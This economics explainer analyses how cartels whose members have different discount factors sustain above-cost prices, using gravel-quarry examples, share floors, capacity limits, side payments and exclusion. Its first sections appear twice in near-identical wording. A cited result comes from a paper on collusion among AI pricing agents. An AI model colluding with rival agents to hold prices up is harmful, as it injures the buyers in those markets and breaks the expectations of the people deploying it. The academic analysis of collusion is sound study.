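# Collusion among members with different discount factors

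## How collusion is enforced and what a discount factor measures

Collusion is an arrangement among rivals to compete less hard than they otherwise would, most often by keeping prices above the competitive level. In a cartel, the explicit form, members meet and agree on prices or market shares. In tacit collusion, rivals reach the same high prices without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. In both forms, members pass up a quick gain now for profits later, so collusion depends heavily on how much each member values future profits. The discount factor measures this as a number between 0 and 1, the value today of one unit of profit received one period later. A patient member has a higher discount factor than an impatient one.

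Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, observe that almost all models of collusion give every firm the same discount factor, an assumption they call unrealistic. The equal case is still the place to start, because it shows the enforcement mechanism most clearly.

### Why the penalty has to lie in the future

Unlike a customer whose supplier breaks an ordinary contract, a cartel member cannot sue over a broken price agreement, because antitrust law usually bans such agreements and suing would mean confessing to one. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, likewise assumes that sellers cannot commit to a price or sign contracts about prices with each other or with outsiders. Members can therefore punish a cheater only through what they do in the market afterwards.

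In a simple example, two quarries sell identical gravel to the same builders, and each produces it for €10 a tonne. At €20 a tonne the builders buy 10,000 tonnes a month, and they buy 1,000 tonnes more for every euro off the price. The quarries' combined profit is highest at €20, the monopoly price, where it is €100,000 a month. If they split the sales evenly, each earns €50,000.

Now suppose one quarry charges €19.90. Every builder switches to it, so it sells 10,100 tonnes and earns €99,990, almost twice its half share, while the other quarry sells nothing. Economists call this defection, which means breaking the collusive agreement for immediate gain, usually by undercutting the agreed price. The other quarry has the same temptation, and the undercutting stops only at €10, where neither earns anything above cost. This is the competitive price, which results when each seller maximises its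 profit for the current period only.

So if the quarries met in the market for a single month, a promise to charge €20 would be worthless. But they meet every month and can react to what happened before, which makes this a repeated game. Neither knows which month will be the last. If they did, they would have no later punishment to fear in that month, and the agreement would tend to fail then, and in turn in each month before it.

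Retaliation can take many forms. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues mention temporary price wars that push profits below their normal level, and actions aimed at one firm in particular. In the Compagnie Maritime Belge case, the argument was that shipping companies had chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted company's ships. Whatever its form, retaliation has to cost the defector more than it gains by defecting. The other members also have to want to carry it out when the time comes, which they may not if it hurts them too. This second requirement is easier to overlook.

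Grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then competing forever, passes that test. Once one quarry has cut its price to €10 for good, the other sells nothing if it charges more and loses money if it charges less, so neither can do better than €10. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from it at any point, even after someone has cheated. For grim trigger to work, each player must compete forever after any defection, including its own. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2004) considers a version in which each player punishes only the other's defections. It fails because a player who has just cheated would have to go back to cooperating while the other punished, and would do better not to.

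### The equal case in numbers

Write δ for the discount factor, with a month as the period. A quarry that stays in the agreement earns €50,000 this month, the same next month (worth 50,000 × δ today), the same the month after (worth 50,000 × δ²), and so on. The series 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), so

value of staying = 50,000 / (1 − δ)

A quarry that defects takes just under €100,000 now and nothing afterwards. It is therefore willing to stay if

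50,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100,000, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2

Under the incentive constraint, a member must gain at least as much by staying in the agreement as by defecting. With a discount factor of 0.6, staying is worth €125,000 and the agreement holds. With 0.4, it is worth about €83,000 and the quarry is better off undercutting. The critical discount factor, the lowest at which the members can sustain the agreement, is 1/2.

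Neither the size of the market nor the agreed price appears in the answer. Doubling the builders' demand doubles both sides of the inequality.

The length of the punishment matters. In the gravel example, a defector gains about €50,000 once and then loses €50,000 for every month of retaliation. One month is never enough, because a loss next month weighs less than an equal gain today. Slantchev works through a game with the same proportions and finds that a two-month punishment needs a discount factor of at least 0.62. For three months the minimum is 0.544, according to *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a course handout on the same game. As the punishment lengthens, the minimum falls towards 1/2 but no lower, because no threat can push a quarry's profit below the zero it can always earn by charging €10.

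The condition tightens as the number of members grows. If n sellers share the profit equally, each gets 1/n of it while everyone cooperates but can take all of it by undercutting. With a larger n, a seller therefore gains more by defecting and gives up less future profit. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the incentive constraint becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/n. When interest is the only reason to discount, they restate this as a maximum interest rate per period of 1/(n − 1).

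| Equal members | Share of each | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |

Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 could hold the monopoly price, but adding a third seller with the same discount factor would bring the price down to cost.

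Ivaldi and colleagues warn that the all-or-nothing result is specific to this very simple case, so these thresholds should not be taken as sharp lines in real markets. They regard a weaker result as robust: very impatient firms cannot collude at all, very patient firms can reach the monopoly price, and in between, a higher discount factor supports a higher price. Capacity limits are enough to make the threshold less sharp. Obara and Zincenko find that when no firm can serve the whole market, firms need more patience to sustain prices closer to the monopoly level, so a group may be able to sustain a moderately high price but not the monopoly price.

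### What goes into a discount factor

A discount factor reflects more than a person's patience. Crosetto, in the teaching slides *repeated games*, includes impatience, the chance of dying before the later rounds, and the interest rate. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out that two people can have the same discount factor for different reasons. One may care less about later payoffs, while the other cares about them as much as current ones but believes that the game will end in any given round with some fixed probability.

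A firm's discount factor depends on the interest rate because money received early can earn a return. A firm that can borrow and lend freely at rate R per period, and that faces no risk, has a discount factor of 1/(1 + R). If the firm has only a probability p of still being in the market next period, and expects to earn nothing after it leaves, its discount factor is p/(1 + R).

If the quarries instead sell on yearly contracts, a period is one year. Quarry A discounts at 8% a year and is sure of being in business next year, so its discount factor is 1/1.08, or about 0.93. Quarry B is in financial trouble, and its lenders charge enough that it discounts at 27.5%. That would give a discount factor of 0.78, still well above 1/2, but B also has only a 60% chance of surviving the year, which lowers the factor to 0.6/1.275, or about 0.47. For every €100 of joint yearly profit, B's half share now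 has a present value of about €94, while undercutting today would earn it €100. B will therefore defect from an equal split, although A, which has the same costs and customers, will not.

The two interest rates in that example come from *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025). A team read 74,000 paragraphs of calls between managers and investors and recorded the minimum return that 1,284 firms demanded of new investments. The average was 15.7% a year, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was 8% to 27.5%. Part of that spread arises because many firms raise the figure to cover head-office costs that they leave out of their project accounts; among those that clearly did not, the average was 11.5%. The sample also over-represents large firms with easy access to finance, so it probably understates how steeply a small, struggling member of a cartel would discount. Firms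 use these rates to judge investments, and the people who set prices may not use them.

Even so, differences in the cost of money can hardly matter by themselves in a small cartel that notices price cuts quickly. If members take a year to notice a price cut, annual interest rates of 8% and 27.5% give discount factors of 0.93 and 0.78, and the firm at 27.5% would narrowly fail the incentive constraint in a group of five equal members. If they take a month, the discount factors are 0.994 and 0.980, and the group would need about fifty equal members before the less patient firm had reason to defect.

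Slow detection can lower the discount factor. Dal Bó counts the time needed to discover cheating among the forces behind it, and if secret discounts go unnoticed for a year, the relevant period is a year, however often prices change. The chance that the relationship ends, which he illustrates with a product becoming obsolete, can also lower the discount factor. Unlike an interest rate, that chance can jump from negligible to large within months.

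Dal Bó also studies a discount factor that is the same for all firms but changes at random from period to period. Collusive prices rise with the level of the discount factor and fall with its volatility. Periods of high patience cannot make up for periods of low patience because profits can never exceed the monopoly level, and lower expected profits weaken the threat of losing them. Interest rates may be a poor source of these changes in the discount factor, though. Gormsen and Huber (2025) report in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* that most firms change their required return less than once in five years, even though they revise their estimate of the cost of capital far more often. I would look first at changes in the odds of survival as a source.

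### Why members of one group differ

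## How collusion is enforced and what a discount factor measures

Collusion is an arrangement among rivals to compete less hard than they otherwise would, usually by keeping a price above the competitive level. In a cartel, the explicit form, members meet and agree on prices or market shares. In tacit collusion, rivals reach the same high prices without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. In both forms, members give up a quick gain now for profits later, so collusion depends heavily on how much each member values future profits. The discount factor measures this as a number between 0 and 1, the value today of one unit of profit received one period later. A patient member has a higher discount factor than an impatient one.

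Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, observe that almost all models of collusion give every firm the same discount factor, and call this assumption unrealistic. This section still starts with equal discount factors because the enforcement mechanism is easiest to see in that case.

### Why the penalty has to lie in the future

Cartel members cannot sue one another for breaking a price agreement, because antitrust law usually bans the agreement and suing would mean admitting to it. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, reflects this in his model by assuming that sellers cannot commit to a price or sign contracts about prices with each other or with outsiders. The other members can therefore punish a seller who breaks the agreement only through what they do in the market afterwards.

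Suppose two quarries sell identical gravel to the same builders, and each tonne costs €10 to produce. At €20 a tonne the builders buy 10,000 tonnes a month, and they buy 1,000 tonnes more for every euro off the price. Together the quarries earn the most at €20, the monopoly price, which brings in €100,000 a month above cost. If they split the sales evenly, each earns €50,000.

Now suppose one quarry charges €19.90. Every builder switches to it, so it sells 10,100 tonnes and earns €99,990, almost twice its half share, while the other quarry sells nothing. Economists call this defection, which means breaking the collusive agreement for immediate gain, usually by undercutting the agreed price. The other quarry has the same incentive, and the undercutting stops only at €10, where neither earns anything above cost. This is the competitive price, which results when each seller maximises its profit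 for the current period only.

If the quarries met in the market for only one month, neither could rely on the other's promise to charge €20. But they meet every month and can react to what happened before, so they are in a repeated game. It matters that neither knows which month will be the last. If they knew, neither would fear retaliation for undercutting in that month, so the agreement would tend to break down then and, by the same reasoning, in each month before it.

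Retaliation can take many forms. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, mentions temporary price wars that push profits below their normal level, and actions aimed at one firm in particular. In the Compagnie Maritime Belge case, for example, the argument was that shipping companies had chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the ships of a targeted company. Retaliation has to cost the defector more than it gained by defecting. A second requirement, which is easier to overlook, is that the other firms must want to carry out the retaliation when the time comes, and they may not if it would hurt them too.

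Grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then competing forever, passes that test. Once one quarry has cut its price to €10 for good, the other sells nothing if it charges more and loses money if it charges less, so neither can do better than €10. A set of strategies is called a subgame perfect equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from it at any point, even after someone has cheated. Slantchev (2004), in a set of lecture notes titled *Game Theory*, considers a naive version of grim trigger in which each player punishes only the other's defections. It fails because a player who has just cheated would have to go back to cooperating while the other punished, and would do better not to. In the working version, each player competes forever after any defection, including its own.

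### The equal case in numbers

Write δ for the discount factor, with a month as the period. A quarry that stays in the agreement earns €50,000 this month, the same next month (worth 50,000 × δ today), the same the month after (worth 50,000 × δ²), and so on. The series 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), so

value of staying = 50,000 / (1 − δ)

A quarry that defects takes just under €100,000 now and nothing afterwards. It is therefore willing to stay if

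50,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100,000, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2

The incentive constraint requires that a member gain at least as much by staying in the agreement as by defecting. With a discount factor of 0.6, staying is worth €125,000 and the agreement holds. With 0.4, staying is worth about €83,000, and the quarry is better off undercutting. The critical discount factor, the lowest at which the members can sustain the agreement, is 1/2.

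Neither the size of the market nor the agreed price appears in the answer. Doubling the builders' demand doubles both sides of the inequality.

A longer punishment lowers the discount factor needed to sustain collusion. In the gravel example, a defector gains about €50,000 once and then loses €50,000 for every month of retaliation. One month is never enough, since a loss next month weighs less than an equal gain today. For a game with the same proportions, Slantchev finds that a two-period punishment needs a discount factor of at least 0.62. A course handout on the same game, *Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives 0.544 for three periods. The requirement falls towards 1/2 as the punishment lengthens. For the quarries it can go no lower, because a quarry can always charge €10 and earn zero, so no threat can push its profit below that.

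The condition tightens as the number of members grows. If n sellers share the profit equally, each gets 1/n of it while everyone cooperates but can take all of it by undercutting. A larger n therefore raises the gain from defecting and reduces the future profit a defector gives up. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the incentive constraint becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/n. Where interest is the only reason to discount, they restate this as a maximum interest rate per period of 1/(n − 1).

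| Equal members | Share of each | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |

Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 could hold the monopoly price, but a third seller with the same discount factor would bring the price down to cost.

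These thresholds are unlikely to be sharp in real markets. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that the all-or-nothing result is specific to this very simple case. They regard a weaker result as robust: very impatient firms cannot collude at all, very patient ones can reach the monopoly price, and in between, a higher discount factor supports a higher price. Limits on capacity are enough to make the threshold less sharp. Obara and Zincenko find that when capacity is limited, prices closer to the monopoly level require more patience, so a group may be able to sustain a moderately high price but not the highest one.

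### What goes into a discount factor

The discount factor measures more than a character trait such as self-control. Crosetto's teaching slides, *repeated games*, include impatience, the chance of dying before the later rounds, and the interest rate. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out that two different people can have the same discount factor: one who cares less about later payoffs, and one who cares about them as much as current payoffs but believes that the game will end in any given round with some fixed probability.

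The discount factor depends on the interest rate because money received early can earn a return. A firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend freely at rate R per period has a discount factor of 1/(1 + R). If the firm instead has probability p of still being in the market next period, and expects to earn nothing after leaving, its discount factor is p/(1 + R).

If the two quarries sell on yearly contracts, a period is a year. Quarry A discounts at 8% a year and is sure of being in business next year, so its discount factor is 1/1.08, or about 0.93. Quarry B is in financial trouble, and its lenders charge so much that it discounts at 27.5%. That alone would give a discount factor of 0.78, which is still above 1/2. But B also sees only a 60% chance of surviving each year, which lowers the factor to 0.6/1.275, or about 0.47. For every €100 of joint yearly profit, B's half share has an expected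 present value of about €94, against €100 for undercutting today. B will therefore defect from an equal split, although A, with the same costs and customers, would have kept to it.

The two interest rates in that example come from *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025). A team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between managers and investors, and recorded the minimum return that 1,284 firms demanded of new investments. The average was 15.7% a year, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was 8% to 27.5%. Part of that spread arises because many firms raise the figure to cover head-office costs that they leave out of their project accounts. Among firms that clearly did not do this, the average was 11.5%. The sample also overrepresents large firms with easy access to finance, so it probably understates how steeply a small, struggling cartel member would discount future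 profits. These are also rates for judging investments, and the people who set prices may not use them.

Even so, the figures are good enough to show that differences in interest rates alone can hardly matter in a small cartel that notices price cuts quickly. If members take a year to notice a price cut, annual interest rates of 8% and 27.5% give discount factors of 0.93 and 0.78, and the firm at 27.5% would just fail the incentive constraint in a group of five equal members. If they take a month, the discount factors are 0.994 and 0.980, and it would take about fifty equal members before the less patient firm had reason to defect.

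Slow detection can lower the discount factor, which Dal Bó says depends partly on the time needed to discover cheating. If secret discounts go unnoticed for a year, the relevant period is a year, however often prices change. The chance that the relationship ends can also lower the discount factor, and Dal Bó gives the example of a product becoming obsolete. Unlike an interest rate, that chance can jump from negligible to large within months.

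Dal Bó also studies a discount factor that is the same for all firms but varies randomly from period to period. Collusive prices rise with its level and fall with its volatility. Patient periods cannot make up for impatient ones because profits can never exceed the monopoly level, and lower expected profits weaken the threat of losing them. Interest rates may be a poor source of such swings, and changes in the odds of survival seem likelier. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, report that most firms change their required return less than once in five years, even though they revise their estimate of the cost of capital far more often.

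### Why members of one group differ

Firms' discount factors differ partly because of their finances. Obara and Zincenko note that one firm may pay more to borrow than its rivals, for example because lenders know less about it, and will then put more weight on early profits. Parilina and Tampieri (2022), in *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion*, add that small firms may find credit hard to get and so face higher rates. They draw on Harrington (1989), *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, an early treatment of cartels whose members have different discount factors. Financial distress affects both parts of the formula, as it did for quarry B, because it raises the firm's interest rate and lowers its chance of still being in business to collect later profits. A firm that plans to sell up or leave the product line is also less likely to collect those profits, even if its finances are sound.

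Firms can also differ in patience because of their managers, who set prices and may have much shorter horizons than the firms themselves. Obara and Zincenko collect several explanations from the finance literature. Managers whose pay depends heavily on the current share price focus on the short term. Managers may also adopt the short horizons of their investors, because they fear losing their jobs if the share price is low. And a manager whose ability the market does not yet know may choose projects that pay off quickly in order to raise their own wage. Parilina and Tampieri mention tenure: a manager who is close to retirement or expects to move to another company may discount future profits heavily, while a newly appointed one may take a longer view. Two firms with the same bank and the same interest rate can therefore differ considerably in patience, and the difference can appear suddenly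 when one of them changes its chief executive.

These explanations are plausible, but most only give reasons to expect patience to differ. The strongest evidence among them is the measured spread in required returns, which covers only the interest part of the discount factor.

When members of a group have different discount factors, economists expect the least patient member to defect first, because its incentive constraint is the first to fail when profits are split equally. They also expect that the others must give it a larger share to keep it in. Obara and Zincenko describe patient firms as willing to do this, and Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, shows for two firms that the smallest share a firm will accept falls as it becomes more patient.

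In theory, if the patient members of a cartel know who is impatient and give them a large enough share of the market, nobody defects, and the only sign of impatience is an unequal division of the market. If the patient members misjudge who is impatient or how much to concede, or refuse to concede enough, the sign is a price war. An observer who sees neither an unequal division nor a price war cannot tell whether the members were equally patient or all patient enough for their differences not to matter.

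## Theory: the share each member must be given to stay

The incentive constraint also fixes how large a share an impatient member needs, once the members may divide sales unequally. Suppose a group earns a joint profit of Π a month and one member always has a share s of the sales. By the same comparison as in the equal case, it stays if

sΠ / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, that is, if s ≥ 1 − δ

The share floor, the smallest market share that satisfies a member's incentive constraint, is 1 − δ, where δ is the member's discount factor. Andersson derives it for two firms. A defector gets one month's joint profit once, and the floor is the share of monthly joint profit that, received forever, is worth as much. An impatient member values later profit less, so it needs a larger share.

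Of the two quarries on yearly contracts, quarry B has a discount factor of 0.47 and needs at least 53% of sales to stay, while quarry A has a discount factor of 0.93 and needs at least 7%. Any division that leaves B with between 53% and 93% of sales gives both quarries enough to stay.

As in the equal case, any agreed price between cost and the monopoly level gives the same minimum share. Above the monopoly price the minimum share rises, as Andersson notes, because a defector would cut to the monopoly price and earn more than the whole group had been earning. If the quarries charged €25 for gravel, their joint profit would fall to €75,000 a month, and a member with a discount factor of 0.6 would need 53% of the sales instead of 40%.

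All this assumes that members can divide sales as they like. In Andersson's model each firm names a share along with its price, and the shares take effect if they add up to one. He defends this assumption by citing Harrington's 2006 survey of about twenty European Commission decisions, in which almost every cartel had coordinated on quantities as well as prices.

### Adding up the floors

The shares of all members add up to the whole market, so an agreement can hold only if the floors add up to no more than one. With n members the floors sum to n minus the sum of the discount factors, and the condition becomes

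average discount factor ≥ (n − 1)/n

The threshold is the same as when all members have equal discount factors, but it applies to their average discount factor. Harrington established this in 1989 for agreements in which prices and shares stay constant.

Take three quarries with discount factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.8, above the threshold of 0.67. If they split the monthly monopoly profit of €100,000 equally, the impatient quarry gets €33,333 a month. That is worth €83,333 to it, so it undercuts the others to take €100,000 at once. It needs a share of at least 40% to stay. With shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, its €40,000 a month is worth exactly €100,000, and it has no reason to leave. Each patient quarry's €30,000 a month is worth €300,000 to it, three times what it could take by undercutting. The patient quarries need only 10% each to stay, so the three minimum shares add up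 to 60%, and the members can bargain over the remaining 40%.

Members with discount factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 need market shares of at least 10%, 40% and 70% to stay in the cartel. These add up to 120%, so no division of the market keeps all three in.

Perhaps such a group could escape the condition by changing the shares from month to month. Obara and Zincenko show that it cannot: if the average discount factor falls short, the competitive price prevails in every period of every equilibrium. The agreement would have to work like a pyramid scheme, with ever larger promises. Let πₜ be the joint profit in month t, and Vₜ the value to a member, in that month, of all its profits from then on. Undercutting must never pay, so every member's Vₜ must be at least πₜ. Call the total excess over all members Eₜ. The members' profits this month add up to πₜ, so

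nπₜ + Eₜ = πₜ + the sum of each member's δ × Vₜ₊₁

Each Vₜ₊₁ is πₜ₊₁ plus that member's excess, which gives

(n − 1)πₜ + Eₜ ≤ k × [(n − 1)πₜ₊₁ + Eₜ₊₁]

where k is either the sum of the discount factors divided by n − 1, or the highest single discount factor, whichever is larger. If the average discount factor is below (n − 1)/n, k is below 1. The quantity in brackets then has to grow by at least a fixed percentage every month, forever. Profits cannot exceed the monopoly level, so the only solution is zero.

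Obara and Zincenko conclude that differences in patience do not in themselves discourage collusion. The group with discount factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 can collude exactly as well as a group whose three members all have 0.8, since the floors add up to 60% in both. Patient members can make up for a very impatient one. If four members have a discount factor of 0.95, a fifth member's can be as low as 0.2, although that member would have to get 80% of the market. Patient members cannot make up for a myopic agent, which has a discount factor of zero and counts only the current period, because its floor is the whole market.

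If members notice price cuts quickly, interest rates alone imply that each needs a small share of the market to stay. Even a firm that discounts at 27.5% a year needs only 2% if detection takes a month, compared with 22% if it takes a year.

In *Leader-Driven Collusion*, Ortner (2026) shows that if price and shares stay constant, a patient leader does best by giving every other member a share of exactly 1 − δ and keeping the rest. With seven firms, and a discount factor of 0.9 for the six followers, each follower gets 10% and the leader keeps 40%. Ortner points out that in the cartels for beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin, large firms ceded share over time to smaller ones to get them to join and to keep them from defecting. This fits the model, but there is little evidence that the smaller firms were less patient. Ortner suggests that a large firm may pay less for capital than its followers,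 but he does not measure any firm's discount factor.

### Capacity limits, side payments and the order of pricing

A seller that cannot serve the whole market gains less by undercutting, so it needs a smaller share to stay. Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, model capacity limits with the same discount factor for all firms. No firm can meet demand at the monopoly price alone, but the remaining firms can always meet demand at the competitive price if any one firm is left out, so punishment drives profits to zero. A defector therefore sells its full capacity for one month. If discount factors differ, each member must be given at least (1 − δ) times its capacity in tonnes, where δ is its own discount factor. The agreement holds if these minimum amounts add up to no more than demand at the agreed price.

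Suppose four quarries can each produce 8,000 tonnes a month, and their discount factors are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Without capacity limits, four members need an average discount factor of at least 0.75 to collude. These quarries average 0.65, so the price would fall to cost. With the capacity limits, each patient quarry must be given at least 1,600 tonnes a month to stay, and the impatient one 6,400, for a total of 11,200. Builders buy that much at €18.80 but only 10,000 tonnes at the monopoly price of €20, so the group can sustain any price up to €18.80 but not the monopoly price. The critical average discount factor therefore depends on the price when capacity is limited, as Obara and Zincenko find.

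Unequal capacities can make collusion easier when members differ in patience. In the gravel example, this happens if the impatient quarry is the small one. If it can produce 5,600 tonnes and each of the others 8,800, total capacity is the same as before, but the floors now add up to 9,760 tonnes, and the group can hold the price at €20.

Cash can replace market share because the incentive constraint depends on profits, not sales. The three quarries with discount factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 could keep an equal split if each patient quarry paid the impatient one €3,333 at the end of every month, raising its monthly profit to €40,000. If the money arrives at the start of the month, the impatient quarry can keep it and then undercut the others, so the total payment must rise from €6,667 to €11,111 to prevent that. With equal costs, side payments do not relax the averaging condition, since they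 only divide the same joint profit differently.

Where costs differ, side payments can also increase joint profit, because the low-cost firm can produce more and compensate the other. Hattori (2021), in *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms*, compares this arrangement with price-fixing without side payments for two firms that differ in both cost and discount factor. If the firms are equally patient, profit-sharing is easier to sustain. If the low-cost firm is also more patient, price-fixing can be the only sustainable form of collusion. The low-cost firm tends to favour profit-sharing and the high-cost firm price-fixing, so they may disagree about which to adopt.

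The floors also depend on everyone setting prices at the same time. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, finds that price leadership, in which some firms publish their prices before others, relaxes the incentive constraints. If a leader cuts its price, followers can undercut it in the same period, so the leader gains nothing by cheating and only a follower is tempted. By that logic, even the quarries with discount factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 could collude if the most patient one always priced last and had at least 10% of the market. They would have to keep to that order every month, and the others would have to be unable to offer builders secret discounts after the last price was published.

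### When shares cannot be moved

Some groups cannot give an impatient member a larger share. If sellers never talk, charging the same price may be the only arrangement they can all recognise, and buyers then decide how much each one sells. Every member's discount factor must therefore reach the same critical level, so whether the collusion lasts depends on the least patient member.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove this for two sellers of similar but not identical products. Both play grim trigger at one common price above the competitive level. The critical discount factor is

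(profit from defecting − profit from colluding) / (profit from defecting − competitive profit)

and the agreement holds if and only if both sellers reach it. The threshold rises with the target price. Suppose each seller has a unit cost of €2 and sells 14 units, minus two for every euro of its own price, plus one for every euro of its rival's. The competitive price is €6, with a profit of €32 each. The monopoly price is €8, with a profit of €36, and a seller that drops back to €6 while its rival stays at €8 earns €40. The threshold at €8 is therefore 4/8, or 0.5. At €7 it is 0.25. Sellers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 can hold €7 but not €8, and their average of 0.6 does not help them.

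Keppo and colleagues present this as a result about differences in patience, which seems to conflict with Obara and Zincenko. The conflict comes from the assumption of one common price. If the sellers in this example can agree on unequal prices, the patient one can charge €8 and the impatient one €7.50. The impatient seller then earns €38.50 and needs a discount factor of only 0.24, even if a defector can choose its best price freely. The patient seller earns €33, barely more than under competition, and needs 0.84. Both sellers' discount factors are high enough. By charging more, the patient seller in effect gives part of its sales to the impatient one, and joint profit is only €0.50 below the maximum.

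Haag and Lagunoff (2003), in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, examine groups in which no such concession is possible. Each member chooses an effort between 0 and 1 every period. Each member gains from the others' effort but does better in the short run by making none. If anyone shirks, all effort ends for good. They look for the highest average effort the group can sustain when each member's effort stays constant over time.

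Pardo (2011), in the lecture slides *Haag and Lagunoff (2007) "On the size and structure of group cooperation"*, gives a two-member example. Each earns 2 if both make full effort and 0 if neither does. If only one makes an effort, it loses 1 and the other earns 4. Two members with discount factors of 0.5 can both sustain full effort, because 2/(1 − 0.5) is exactly the 4 that a shirker takes. With 0.75 and 0.25, the impatient member will make only half an effort. The patient member still makes a full one, and the average drops to 0.75. Haag and Lagunoff's formulas for two members show what happens as the gap widens further while the average discount factor stays at 0.5:

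| Discount factors | Effort of patient member | Effort of impatient member | Highest average effort | Shares that would hold the monopoly price for two quarries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25% and 75% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 20% and 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10% and 90% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% and 95% |

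Haag and Lagunoff prove that a wider spread of discount factors around the same average lowers cooperation in groups of any size. Each increase in a member's patience raises its effort by less than the last, and by nothing once it is doing all it can, while each decrease lowers its effort by more than the last. When an impatient member reduces its effort, a patient one has less to lose from a breakdown and reduces its effort too.

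In the last column of the table, which uses the same pairs of discount factors, the spread does no harm. The results differ because the quarries can move profit between them at no cost to the group, while in the effort game the patient member can favour the impatient one only by tolerating its shirking. This is wasteful because when the impatient member drops from full to half effort, it gains 1 and the patient one loses 1.5. If the members could pay each other in cash, the averaging result would hold again. With discount factors of 0.75 and 0.25, a payment of 1 per period from the patient member to the impatient one gives them 1 and 3, exactly what each needs to keep making full effort. An earlier version, Haag and Lagunoff (2002), states another restriction, that a member chooses one effort level towards the whole group and so cannot treat partners differently.

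Their second finding is that the number of members makes no difference to average effort in this game when everyone has the same discount factor, but a larger group can do better when discount factors differ. Doubling a pair with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.2 to a group of four raises average effort from 0.62 to 0.68. Each patient member now has a patient partner as well as two impatient ones, so it has more to lose and moves up to full effort. Each impatient member now has an impatient partner too and cuts back, but only from 0.37 to 0.35, because it cares less about how others will respond. But doubling a pair with 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the average slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72, because the patient member was already at full effort and could not raise it further.

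Among sellers of identical goods, doubling the group can only make collusion harder, because it doubles the sum of the minimum shares members need to stay. A seller who undercuts gains the whole market however many sellers there are, whereas Haag and Lagunoff designed their payoffs so that group size alone does not change the temptation to shirk. They acknowledge that their restriction to constant effort matters more when patience differs, because a group might reward impatient members early and patient ones later.

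### Leaving the impatient member out

Excluding the least patient of the three quarries, whose discount factors are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, may not help the other two, even though their minimum shares add up to only 50%. The excluded quarry can still compete. If it can serve the whole market, it undercuts them by a few cents and takes every customer, and the price falls back to cost.

An outsider with limited capacity does less damage to a cartel. In Bos and Harrington's model, outsiders price just below the cartel and sell everything they can produce, and the members share the remaining demand. The cartel makes a profit only if the outsiders' capacity is smaller than demand at the cartel price. Because the cartel does not react to what an outsider does, the outsider acts myopically whatever its discount factor.

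The four quarries with capacities of 8,000 tonnes and discount factors of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 show when exclusion pays:

| Arrangement | Price | Monthly profit of each patient quarry | Monthly profit of the impatient quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four with equal shares | €10 | €0 | €0 |
| Impatient quarry left out | €16 | €12,000 | €48,000 |
| All four, impatient quarry sells 6,400 of 12,500 tonnes | €17.50 | €15,250 | €48,000 |

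If the group can only split sales equally, the impatient quarry would break any agreement that included it, and the other three do much better colluding without it. The outsider does better still, since it sells at full capacity while the others keep the price up by restricting their own sales. If the group can divide sales unequally, keeping the impatient quarry in is better for the patient ones and no worse for the impatient one. An outsider sells its whole capacity, but a member with a discount factor of 0.2 can be kept in the group with sales of 80% of its capacity, which leaves the others more of the market. So within this model, exclusion makes sense only for a group that cannot make concessions or cannot agree on them.

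Bos and Harrington find another reason for incomplete cartels, unrelated to patience. If members sell in proportion to their capacity, a very small firm prefers to stay out, because joining would hardly raise the price but would force it to cut its sales. Incomplete cartels are common. Bos and Harrington cite a study in which 53 of 54 international cartels lacked some producers, and the case of vitamin B1, where growing Chinese supply reduced the cartel's share of the world market from 70% to 52% in three years. None of these examples shows that a firm chose or had to stay out because of a low discount factor.

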